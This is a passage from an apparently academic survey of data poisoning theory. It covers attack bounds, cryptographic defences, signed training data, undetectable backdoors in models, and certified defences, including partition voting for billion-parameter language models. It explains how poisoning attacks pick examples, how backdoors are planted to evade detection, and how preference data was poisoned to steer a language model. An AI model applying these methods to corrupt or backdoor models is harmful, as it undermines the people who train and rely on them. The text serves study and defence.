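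To see why the method works in general, consider how the chance of failure moves when nobody interferes. It goes up with some examples and down with others, with no overall tendency either way. After the last example it must be exactly 0 or 1, because by then training either fails or it doesn't. Replacements push it upwards, so the attacker's only worry is that the examples it leaves alone will drag the chance down to 0. Each of them moves it by less than about τ, and the ups and downs largely cancel, so over m examples they add up to something like τ√m. Azuma's inequality, which bounds sums of this kind, puts the probability of a total fall of μ at no more than about

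e^(−μ² / (2mτ²)).

The attacker makes this small by choosing τ well below μ/√m. If the chance does not end at 0, it ends at 1, and training fails.

Each replacement also improves the chance by at least about τ, compared with what the honest example would have done on average. The chance cannot rise by more than 1 − μ in total, so the attacker makes at most about (1 − μ)/τ replacements on average. With the threshold that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody chose, the average number of changed examples is at most

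(2/μ) · √(m · ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

For a target of ρ = 90%, the square root is about 1,731 when m is a million. If the learner fails 10% of the time without an attack (μ = 10%), the bound is about 34,600 examples, or 3.5% of the data. For 100 million examples it is about 346,000, or 0.35%, since the number of changes grows only with the square root of the sample size. But if μ is 1%, the attacker may need to change about 346,000 of a million examples, more than a third of the data. When μ is below about 0.35%, the bound for a million examples exceeds the sample size, so it doesn't guarantee that changing only part of the data is enough.

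These bounds hold for every deterministic learner, but a particular learner can be much easier to attack. The supplier filter, for example, takes only 2.3 changes. No attacker can always succeed with far fewer than √m changes, because a typical sample for the invoice filter needs 641 changes whatever the attacker does.

### Rare failures

The factor 1/μ comes from measuring every step in percentage points. A loss of 0.003 points hardly matters when the chance of failure is 10%, but it ends the attack when that chance starts at 0.003%. With such a small initial chance, the attacker must react to much smaller changes and make many more replacements.

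Etesami and colleagues solved this by measuring changes as ratios. Their attacker replaces an example if the best candidate would multiply the chance of failure by at least e^λ, where λ is a small number, or if the original would divide that chance by at least e^λ. An original example that would reduce the chance from a positive number to 0 always meets the second condition. So if the attacker's estimates were exact, the chance could never reach 0, and training would always fail.

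They count replacements by following the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise from ln μ to ln 1 = 0, a total of ln(1/μ). Each replacement contributes at least λ. The examples that the attacker leaves alone lower the logarithm slightly on average, by at most λ²/2 each. If N is the average number of replacements, this gives

λN − mλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

Choosing the best λ turns this into

N ≤ √(2m · ln(1/μ)),

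apart from a small correction for errors in the estimates. The initial failure probability now appears only inside a logarithm. The table gives the bounds for a sample of a million examples. The 2018 efficient attack aims for a failure probability of 90%, and the other two for practically certain failure.

| Failure probability before the attack | Unlimited attacker (2018) | Efficient attacker (2018) | Efficient attacker (2019) |
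| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,073 | 34,600 | 2,146 |
| 1% | 1,517 | 346,000 | 3,035 |
| 0.1% | 1,858 | more than the whole sample | 3,717 |
| One in a million | 2,628 | more than the whole sample | 5,257 |

The 2019 bound for the efficient attacker is twice the bound for the unlimited one. Both are upper bounds, so the true gap for a given learner could be larger or smaller, but the efficient attacker never needs to poison more than a small share of a large sample.

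However, simulation takes time. To estimate a chance of one in a million, the attacker must train the learner several million times just to see a few failures. The attacker in Etesami and colleagues' proof gives up if the chance falls too low to estimate, and they prove that this rarely happens. Their attack runs in time polynomial in m and 1/μ, so it is efficient only if μ is not too small, for example if μ shrinks no faster than 1/m or 1/m².

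So a limit on computation could help the learner. Suppose the learner fails on a chosen input with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An attacker with unlimited computation can still make it fail every time by changing around 5,900 examples out of a million. An efficient attacker who relies on simulation would never see a failure, and wouldn't know which examples to change. It might find another attack by studying how the learner works, but these theorems don't provide one. They therefore rule out protection through computational limits only for learners with a noticeable failure rate.

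### What the theorems require of the learner and the attacker

The attack makes a failure more likely, but only if honest data can already cause that failure. If no correctly labelled sample makes the filter misjudge a particular email, this attacker can't make it do so either. The same limit applies when the attacker targets overall error. Suppose a learner's error exceeds 5% when it is trained on one honest sample in ten, and no correctly labelled sample pushes the error above 6%. The attacker can make an error slightly below 5% very likely, with the shortfall arising because it has to estimate the error from samples, but it can't raise the error to 10%.

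This is also why the theorems do not contradict proofs that some learners keep their overall error low under poisoning. With enough data, a good learner's chance of exceeding its target error may shrink exponentially as m grows. If that chance were e^(−m/100), for instance, the bound for the unlimited attacker would be about 7% of the sample, however large m is, and the efficient attack would take exponential time. A single borderline input is a much easier target, because a learner with excellent overall accuracy can still get that input wrong when trained on one in ten of the samples it might draw.

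The theorem also requires the learner to be deterministic. If a filter ignores its training data and gives the wrong answer at random with probability 10%, no change to the data can raise that probability. Real training often involves some randomness, such as the random starting weights of a neural network. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the attacker can then define failure in terms of the whole range of models that the data might produce. For example, it could aim for data from which training gives a bad model more than half the time. The theorem still applies, but μ is now the probability that an honest sample has this property. If the attacker knows the random numbers that the learner will use, it can treat the learner as deterministic.

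The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can inspect every example and replace whichever it likes, even though it changes only a few. Under the random selection in the 2017 paper, control of 100,000 examples out of a million guarantees only that the chance of failure rises from 10% to 11%. With free choice, about 2,100 changes make failure practically certain. By this comparison, the freedom to choose examples helps the attacker far more than unlimited computation does. A dishonest employee with access to the training set might have that freedom, but a spammer who can only send mail does not. In the supplier example, adding emails achieves nothing, because the attacker cannot remove the supplier's messages.

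### The cost in training runs

The 2018 attack takes on the order of m² training runs for m examples, by a rough calculation that does not come from any of these papers. The error in a simulated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so an estimate accurate to 1/√m takes on the order of m training runs. The attacker needs at least one such estimate for each example.

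For a spam filter with 10,000 training emails, this is 100 million runs. At one second per run, a thousand machines would finish in a little over a day. For a million examples, the number rises to a trillion, and the same machines would need about 32 years even if each run still took only a second.

The estimate is low. In the million-example case with μ at 10%, the threshold of 0.003 percentage points is about 30 times smaller than 1/√m, so estimating reliably at that threshold takes about 30² times as many runs, which is about a billion instead of a million. The attacker also has to test several candidates for each example. The running time that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody state is far higher still, growing with the twelfth power of the number of examples, because they only needed it to be polynomial.

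A successful attack may need much less computation than the m² figure, which is for a method that works on any deterministic learner and treats it as a black box. An attacker who understands a simple learner can often skip the simulations. For the invoice filter, the attacker could calculate the chance of failure with a textbook formula, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no simulated training. Nobody has such a formula for a large neural network, so an attacker who wanted the guarantee would have to do the training runs. With a larger sample, the attack requires a smaller share of poison but more computation. Going from a million examples to 100 million cuts the share to a tenth and multiplies the number of training runs by ten thousand, and each run takes longer.

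## Cryptographic constructions that exploit the attacker's limits

An attacker with unlimited time can forge a digital signature, but an efficient attacker cannot if one-way functions exist. Garg, Jha and colleagues used this difference in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) to build classifiers that provably withstand efficient attackers but fail against unlimited ones. They describe this as the first proof that computational hardness can help a learner in this way.

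The theorems apply only when the training data are clean and an attacker alters test inputs after training, so they don't cover poisoning. Signatures can protect training data too, but the guarantees are different.

### Signing test inputs

In the setting of Garg and colleagues, the attacker receives a test input, can change up to a fixed number of its bits, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. The classifier can also refuse to answer. Refusing an altered input counts as a success for the defender, but refusing an unaltered one counts as an error, so the classifier cannot succeed by refusing every input.

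The simplest version of the construction starts with any classifier that is usually right but can be fooled by small changes to its input. A trusted party signs every input, and the classifier rejects inputs whose signatures are invalid. An efficient attacker who alters an input can't forge a valid signature for the altered version, but an attacker with unlimited computation can.

Garg and colleagues saw two problems with this version. First, the learner would need the public verification key as well as its examples, and a designer who may give the learner extra information could just give it a finished robust classifier. Second, only someone with the secret key could generate examples. They therefore generate a fresh pair of keys for each input and put the public key inside the input, next to the signature. An attacker could then substitute its own public key and sign with the matching secret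 key, so they store the public key in an error-correcting code with enough redundancy that the attacker's permitted changes can't make it decode to a different key.

Suppose, for example, that the encoded key takes up 100,000 bits, its code can correct 5,000 errors, and a signature takes 500 bits. Suppose also that changing 20 bits of the input can fool the original classifier. An unlimited attacker then needs at most 520 changes, 20 for the input and up to 500 for the forged signature. An efficient attacker fails even with 5,000 changes, except on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

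Some systems cannot refuse to answer, such as a car reading a traffic sign. For these, Garg and colleagues built a task in which inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature and inputs labelled 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if it finds any valid copy. An attacker who wants to turn a 1 into a 0 must spoil every copy, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but an efficient attacker cannot forge it. The classifier therefore makes almost no mistakes against an efficient attacker, while an unlimited one can make it wrong half the time.

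The signatures would be unnecessary if some other classifier for the same task could resist unlimited attackers too. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues started from tasks, built by other researchers, on which an unlimited attacker can fool any classifier that an efficient learner produces. Adding signatures to such a task doesn't change this, but it makes possible a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

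In 2018, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave an efficient attack that finds small changes that fool a classifier. Their theorem is consistent with these results because it requires the parts of an input to be independent of one another, and a signature depends on everything it signs. Ordinary photographs and emails don't carry such signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification.

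### Any gap implies hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If a learner is noticeably safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, not just in rare worst cases. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

The proof turns the attacker's task into solving a Boolean formula. Each formula is built from a trained classifier and a random test input, and it has a solution exactly when some permitted change to the input fools the classifier. If an unlimited attacker succeeds 60% of the time and no efficient attacker succeeds more than 20% of the time, then 60% of these formulas have solutions, but no efficient algorithm can solve more than 20% of them. The proof then bundles many formulas into one problem that requires solutions to at least 40% of them. Almost every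 bundle has a solution, but an efficient algorithm will sometimes fail to find it. Combining many bundles makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

The argument holds only if an efficient algorithm can sample from the distribution of examples, one can easily check that a change is within the permitted limit, and the gap between the two success rates does not shrink too fast as the inputs grow.

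The same reasoning appears to work for targeted poisoning, although Garg and colleagues don't discuss it. If training is efficient and deterministic, a formula can express that some permitted change to the training set makes the filter misjudge a chosen email. If a poisoner with unlimited computation could find such changes noticeably more often than any efficient one, then NP would again have to contain hard problems. Any proof that the attacker's limits help in this way must therefore assume that such problems exist or prove that they do, and proving it would settle whether P equals NP.

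The constructions need one-way functions, and for very short signatures they need functions that take exponential time to invert. The converse yields something weaker, namely puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions may be unknown even to whoever generates them. Whether the converse also implies one-way functions is an open question in the paper.

### Smaller models against weaker attackers

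Limiting the attacker's computation can also reduce the size of the model a learner needs. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) constructs a task in which the attacker again alters test inputs. A model with a constant number of parameters can withstand efficient attackers on this task, but any model that withstands computationally unlimited attackers must be far larger.

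Each input contains two copies of its label. One is signed, and the other is masked by a bit that depends on the input and on a long string P, which is the same for every input. An efficient attacker can't forge signatures, so the model can read the signed copy and doesn't have to store P. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge a signature for the opposite label, so the model has to use the masked copy. The model can unmask that copy only if its parameters store roughly as much information as P contains.

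The string's length can be any chosen polynomial. In one of the paper's examples, with security parameter λ, the inputs have length about λ^0.1 and P has length λ⁵. Garg and colleagues also show that the opposite can happen, since a learner that has to be efficient may need a larger model than one with unlimited time. They don't claim that either effect explains the size of real neural networks.

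### Signing the training data

In the 2019 constructions, the training examples are also signed, because they come from the same distribution as the test inputs, but no attacker tampers with them. The following calculation applies signatures against poisoning. It is not a published theorem, but it uses only the definitions of the noise models and standard counting arguments.

Suppose every honest source has a secret key and signs each input together with its label. The learner knows the matching public keys and discards any example without a valid signature. The attacker can intercept examples on their way to the learner but has no secret key. An efficient attacker can't relabel an example or invent a new one, so it can only drop or repeat the examples it intercepts.

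Under malicious noise, each honest example survives with probability at least 1 − η, and every label the learner keeps is correct. The examples that the attacker can't touch are chosen at random, so they are still a fair sample from the honest source. Given enough examples, a learner that picks any function consistent with all the remaining data can then reach any target error for any fixed η below 1.

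Suppose the learner chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules and wants an error below 5%. A rule with an error of 5% or more fits an honest example with probability at most 0.95, so the chance that at least one such rule fits all of 1,450 honest examples is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.95¹⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who controls 90% of 16,000 examples leaves around 1,600 honest ones, which is enough. The attacker can add repeats of signed examples, but these only eliminate rules that were wrong anyway. Without signatures, the learner could not guarantee this error once the attacker controlled 4.76% of the data.

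The gain is smaller under nasty noise, where the attacker chooses which examples to replace. Blanc and colleagues point out that replacing an example means removing it and adding another, and signatures prevent only the second step. With 10,000 examples and η at 5%, the attacker can remove 500. ERM finds a function that fits everything left, so on the original clean sample it can be wrong only on those 500. Its error is about η, instead of the 2η an attacker can force when the data are unsigned. For a target error of 5%, signatures raise the tolerable noise rate from 2.5% to 5%.

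Signatures can also reduce the learner's own computation. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) cites linear classifiers as a class that is easy to learn from correct labels but NP-hard to fit when the labels may be wrong. Once the learner has discarded the unsigned examples, the remaining labels are correct, and linear programming can find a classifier that fits them all.

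Signing the examples could even remove the advantage that cryptography gives the attacker in the hidden-key class of Blanc and colleagues, where a nasty attacker erases the key by relabelling examples. The attacker could then delete parts of the key but not change them. The learner that Blanc and colleagues designed for malicious noise already copes with missing parts, so it should also cope here.

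### How this compares with proved results

For the malicious case, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved in 2017 that learning is still possible when an attacker tampers with training examples at any constant rate below 100%, provided that the tampered examples are correctly labelled and their positions are chosen at random. The same result holds if the attacker picks the positions without seeing the examples there. This attacker may submit any correctly labelled example, which is more freedom than an outsider has when the data are signed. The model assumes that the attacker's labels are correct. Signatures would enforce this, provided that the honest sources label their examples correctly.

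The result is negative if the attacker sees each example before deciding whether to replace it. Suppose there are 40 equally likely inputs and two possible targets that differ on only one of them. That input makes up about 2.5% of the data, so an attacker who can replace 5% of the examples can almost always replace every copy of it with a correctly labelled copy of another input. The learner then has no information about the missing label and will be wrong on 2.5% of all inputs for one of the two targets. The attacker doesn't need to forge any signatures, because it only repeats honest examples.

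Mahloujifar and colleagues proved in this way that either the error or the chance of failure must be at least on the order of the attacker's budget, and they asked whether any learner matches this limit. The counting argument for nasty noise shows that one does for classes with finite VC dimension. The argument requires only that the remaining labels are correct, so it works even if the replacements are new examples rather than repeats.

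Signatures do much less against targeted poisoning. In the earlier supplier example, the attacker could make failure certain by removing about 2.3 messages on average. An outsider who can choose which messages to intercept can do the same even if the messages are signed. The sources could number their messages so that the learner would notice gaps, but it still wouldn't know what the missing ones contained.

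### Forgers and insiders

If the attacker can forge signatures, they give no protection, and the tolerable rate of malicious noise falls back to ε/(1 + ε). Hopkins and colleagues show that a learner with unlimited time can approach this rate for any learnable class, even when it knows the inputs come from a restricted family of distributions. With signed data and a target error of 5%, the learner therefore tolerates any fixed rate below 100% from an efficient outsider, but less than 4.76% from one with unlimited computation.

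A poisoner with a valid signing key can do whatever a forger can, without the computation needed to forge signatures. The poisoner may have stolen the key or may be a legitimate source. If everyone who sent mail to the SpamBayes filter had signed it, the spammer would have signed the dictionary emails too. A signature proves who submitted an example, but the learner still has to decide whom to trust.

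A cap on the number of examples per key limits the damage, but an attacker who can also block honest data needs fewer poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker gains control of a random half of 10,000 examples and discards the honest data in that half, leaving the learner with 5,000 honest examples. In the two-input attack for a target error of 5%, the disputed input appears in about 250 of these, so 250 signed copies with the wrong label are enough to defeat the learner. With ordinary malicious noise on 10,000 examples, the attacker needs 476 poisoned examples.

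### The precedent in coding theory

Coding theorists have studied attackers with limited computation for much longer. A sender adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after a channel has corrupted some of the bits. In the Hamming model, the channel may corrupt any bits, up to a fixed share, and has unlimited time to choose them. *Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes in Computationally Bounded Channels* (2018) recounts Richard Lipton's 1994 argument that this model is too pessimistic, and that one can model real channels as polynomial-time algorithms.

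Against an unlimited channel, a receiver who must identify one message can correct e errors only if every two codewords differ in at least 2e + 1 places. If two were closer, the channel could deliver a string halfway between them, and the receiver could not tell which was sent. The learner has a similar problem when two target functions produce the same training data. In a long binary code that carries information at a constant rate, some pair of codewords differs in at most about half its places, so the receiver can't correct more than about a quarter of the bits.

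In Lipton's scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret. They use it to shuffle the bits of the codeword and mask their values, so the channel can't tell which bits would do the most damage, and its errors are no worse than random ones. *Error Correction by Structural Simplicity* (2015) says this scheme achieves the Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which anyone can communicate reliably through random errors. When a quarter of the bits are wrong, the capacity is about 0.19 message bits per transmitted bit, while an ordinary code for an unlimited channel has a rate of essentially zero. Because the channel's computation is limited, the two sides can start with a short secret key and stretch it into a long sequence that looks random to the channel.

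In 2005 Silvio Micali, Chris Peikert, Madhu Sudan and David Wilson replaced the shared secret with a signature. Their sender signs the message and then encodes it with a list-decodable code. When there are too many errors for a unique answer, such a code still lets the receiver narrow the possibilities to a short list. The channel can cause other messages to appear on this list but can't sign them, so the receiver picks the one with a valid signature. (The sender also has to mark each message as new, because the channel could otherwise reuse an old signed one.)

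With this method, a binary code can correct any share of errors below one half, instead of one quarter. For large alphabets, a code with information rate R can correct a share of up to 1 − √R, compared with (1 − R)/2 against an unlimited channel. At R = 1/4, this is 50% instead of 37.5%. The 2022 construction by Garg and colleagues also combines a signature with a list-decodable code, so its classifier can recover the label after tampering instead of refusing. *Computationally Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes, Revisited* (2023) applies signatures to codes that let a receiver recover one part of a message by reading only a small part of the codeword.

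Coding theory also helps explain why signing training data halves the damage from nasty noise. A code that can correct e errors can fill in 2e erasures, since the receiver knows which symbols are missing. Signatures similarly prevent an attacker from inserting false examples, so that he can only remove true ones. The analogy is limited because a sender can spread each piece of a message over the whole codeword, which lets the receiver recover all of it, while people who contribute training data don't coordinate in this way. If the attacker removes the only examples of some kind of input, the learner may be unable to infer their labels from the rest of the data.

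### When hardness protects a backdoor

Cryptography can also help an attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

A defender may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied this as a game. The attacker starts with an honest function and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. It must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on only a tiny share of all inputs. The defender gets a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger. The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who picked its own could choose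 an input for which the defender has no way of knowing the honest output.

An efficient defender can provably succeed whenever the class of functions has an efficient PAC learner. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and trains a fresh model on them. It then flags the input it is checking if the fresh model and the suspect function disagree on it. Suppose the learner needs 1,000 examples and the attacker has changed the output on one input in 100,000. The sample has about a 99% chance of missing every changed input, so the fresh model learns the honest function and will probably give the honest answer on the trigger.

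Detection can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. If all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who changes the output on very few of them has to put the trigger at the end of an unusually long series of tests, so the defender can detect it by counting the tests.

For arbitrary polynomial-size circuits, they proved that no efficient defender can succeed, assuming that the attacker can use one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, rests on stronger assumptions than ordinary signatures do. A defender with unlimited time could still recognise the trigger if the share of changed inputs is small enough, so the limit on the defender's computation protects the attacker here.

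The attackers in both papers shape the finished model directly. A poisoner has less control, because it can produce only models that the victim's training algorithm would output on the altered data. Neither paper proves that poisoned examples alone could plant a backdoor this hard to find.

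## Certificates computed for trained models

After training a model on untrusted data, its owner can sometimes compute a certificate for a prediction, which is a proof that no attacker can change that prediction with up to k poisoned examples. The proof holds however much computation the attacker uses. A certificate applies to one training set, one training method and one input, so its guarantee can be much stronger than a worst-case theorem's. A certified prediction may still be wrong, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate of a given size.

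### Voting among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified neural networks against an attacker who may insert or delete any examples. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of many parts.
2. The learner trains a separate model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

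The hash must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's place in the list, one insertion could move all the later examples into different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 models vote on an email, 60 for "ham" and 40 for "spam". An inserted example affects one part and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case it turns a ham vote into a spam vote, which narrows the margin by two, so ten insertions produce a 50–50 tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. If ham is class 0 and spam is class 1, ham still wins, and the certificate is 10. If the 60 votes had been for spam, the tie would have gone to ham, so the certificate would be only 9. In general it is

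⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the strongest rival sets the number.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version may be in one part and the new version in another. A certificate of 10 therefore covers ten insertions but only five replacements. The owner can compute the certificate without a clean copy of the data. If an attacker inserted ten of the training examples, deleting them would give the clean data, and the vote on that data would have had the same winner.

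*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The owner computes the certificate for the input with the trigger already in it.

### What the vote costs

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). At least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified against the number of insertions or deletions in the fourth column.

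| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single part's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
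| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

An ordinary network trained on all of MNIST classifies more than 99% of test images correctly. The vote that gives a certificate of 448 images, about 0.75% of the data, is three or four percentage points less accurate. The loss is far larger on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy and the vote is at least 20 points lower, with a certificate of nine images, or 0.018% of the data.

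A certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so a large one needs many parts, which leaves fewer examples in each. With 3,000 parts, an MNIST model is trained on about 20 digits and still gets half the test images right, but a CIFAR-10 model trained on 50 photographs is little better than guessing. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several models, in a planned pattern.

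The certificates grow much larger if the attacker can only change labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be split into separate parts. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's median certificate rises to 392 label changes and the accuracy to 89.02%. The certificate grows more than fortyfold because of the restriction on what the attacker can change, while the attacker's computation remains unlimited.

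### Random samples and added noise

Bagging replaces the fixed parts with random samples of the training data. Suppose each model trains on 500 random draws from 50,000 examples, and the attacker has replaced 50 of them. The probability that a sample contains none of the 50 is (1 − 50/50,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The other 39% of models could all switch from the winner to its rival, so this simple argument certifies any prediction whose lead exceeds 79 percentage points. Published proofs give tighter bounds. Because the owner can train models on only some of the possible samples, the vote shares are estimates, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

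Bagging is a form of randomised smoothing, in which the learner averages its predictions over random changes to the data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine sampling with random noise in the training inputs, the labels and the test input. They separately limit how many examples the attacker may alter, how far it may move each input, how far it may change each label, and how much it may alter the test input. For each set of limits, they bound how much the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy datasets, and use this to bound how much it can shift the average prediction. Several earlier certificates are special cases of their method.

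### The gap between a certificate and an attack

A certificate is a floor on the learner's tolerance against every attacker. An attack that somebody has actually carried out is a ceiling, at least for attackers with similar resources. If the attack was efficient, the quantities come in this order:

certificate ≤ tolerance against unlimited attackers ≤ tolerance against efficient attackers < size of the attack.

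Limits on the attacker's computation can only explain the gap between a learner's true tolerance against an unlimited attacker and its true tolerance against a limited one, and usually nobody knows either. The certificate may be low because the proof is loose, and the best known attack may use more poisoned data than necessary because nobody has found a better one. Comparing the two also makes sense only if they refer to the same learner, goal and permitted changes. For example, a certificate for a vote of 50 models does not apply to the single network that most people would train instead.

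The usual voting certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to turn a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changes each vote would take, then find the set of votes the attacker could turn with the fewest changes in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten models vote 8 to 2 and the leading class wins ties. The attacker must turn four votes, so the usual certificate is 3. If each of those votes takes at least 40 label changes, the attacker needs at least 160, so the tighter proof gives a certificate of 159 for the same data, models and attacker.

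On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes certified by this method with ten parts was up to 26.5% higher than by the usual method with 1,000 parts. The usual method with ten parts cannot certify more than 5 label changes. These results apply only to label changes and to a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks that allows exact calculation.

### Worst-case loss after removing outliers

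Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded a model's overall error instead of certifying single predictions. In their setting, the attacker adds poisoned examples to a clean dataset, and the defender deletes every example too far from the centre of its class. The defender then trains a linear classifier by minimising a convex loss, which measures how badly the classifier fits the data.

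Let p be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any classifier θ, define

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + p × (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter).

The combined loss of θ is at most U(θ), whichever points the attacker chooses. The defender's classifier minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss is also at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed U(θ) either. U(θ) is therefore an upper bound on the damage for every θ, and the task is to find a θ that makes it small.

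The argument assumes that the dataset is large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on fresh data, and that the filter removes so little useful clean data that the model hardly changes.

To lower the bound, the algorithm repeatedly finds the worst point that passes the filter and adjusts θ to fit it. The points it collects form an attack. With a convex loss and enough steps, the combined loss that this attack causes approaches the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues saw this on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s (13,007 training images) and dogs from fish (1,800). Measured by combined loss, an efficient algorithm found attacks about as harmful as any that an unlimited attacker could make. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified test errors of at most 7% and 10%, respectively, and no attack they tried caused a test error above 4%.

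Text was harder to handle because a review contains a whole number of copies of each word, which makes finding the worst permitted point a hard integer problem. For a collection of 25,000 film reviews, the solver could not find even an approximate solution, and a large gap remained between the bound and the attack. Limited computation might explain the gap, but the bound also allowed fractions of a word, so it may just be loose. The attack still raised the error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data.

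These results assume a filter that knows the true centre of each class, but a real filter has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, an attack that moved the centres raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, although both image tasks remained certifiably safe up to 5% poison. Attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later defeated other outlier filters. Computing the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bound to compare defences at the design stage. It doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex and an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution.

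### Following every step of training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single neural network trained in roughly the usual way. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters using the average gradient over a batch of examples. The method keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could have caused so far. If all the parameter values in the final intervals give the same prediction, that prediction is certified.

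For example, suppose the learner limits each example's gradient for a parameter to between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace 100 examples in a batch of 10,000. The attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by up to 0.002 in either direction at each step, or 0.2 after 100 steps. The true interval is wider, because a shifted parameter also changes the gradients of the honest examples.

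The intervals quickly become too wide to be useful because they combine the worst cases for every parameter, which no real poisoned dataset could produce at once. They also widen with larger networks and longer training. On MNIST with label changes, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their certificates beat partition voting, although the voting method they compared against used 3,000 models.

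Retraining only the last layers of a small network gave better results. In one experiment, the network learned to recognise an additional eye disease from batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. This allowance applies to each batch separately, so it isn't directly comparable with a certificate for a whole dataset.

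*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids loose bounds by describing the attack, the training and the test in a single optimisation problem. The exact solution gives the worst possible attack, and therefore a guarantee against all others. So far this works only for small models.

### Language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended partition voting to language models with one to four billion parameters. Its certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the voters start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

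The paper's largest experiment split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The 500 models then voted on which tool to call. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, while running one model took 0.3 seconds.

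Free text is harder to certify because a language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts. Plain voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of a response on average against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. They got longer guarantees by certifying only that the attacker could not make the model continue a particular harmful response. That guarantee covered eight or nine tokens even against nine poisoned examples.

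They also tested an existing attack that tries to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack altered 10% of the preference data and succeeded in up to 49% of cases against single models, but in less than 6% against a vote of 20 models. No certificate for 20 votes can exceed ten examples, so the vote resisted far more poison than its certificate covers. But an attacker who planned for the vote might do better, so this result may overstate the true tolerance.

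### The best possible error under targeted poisoning

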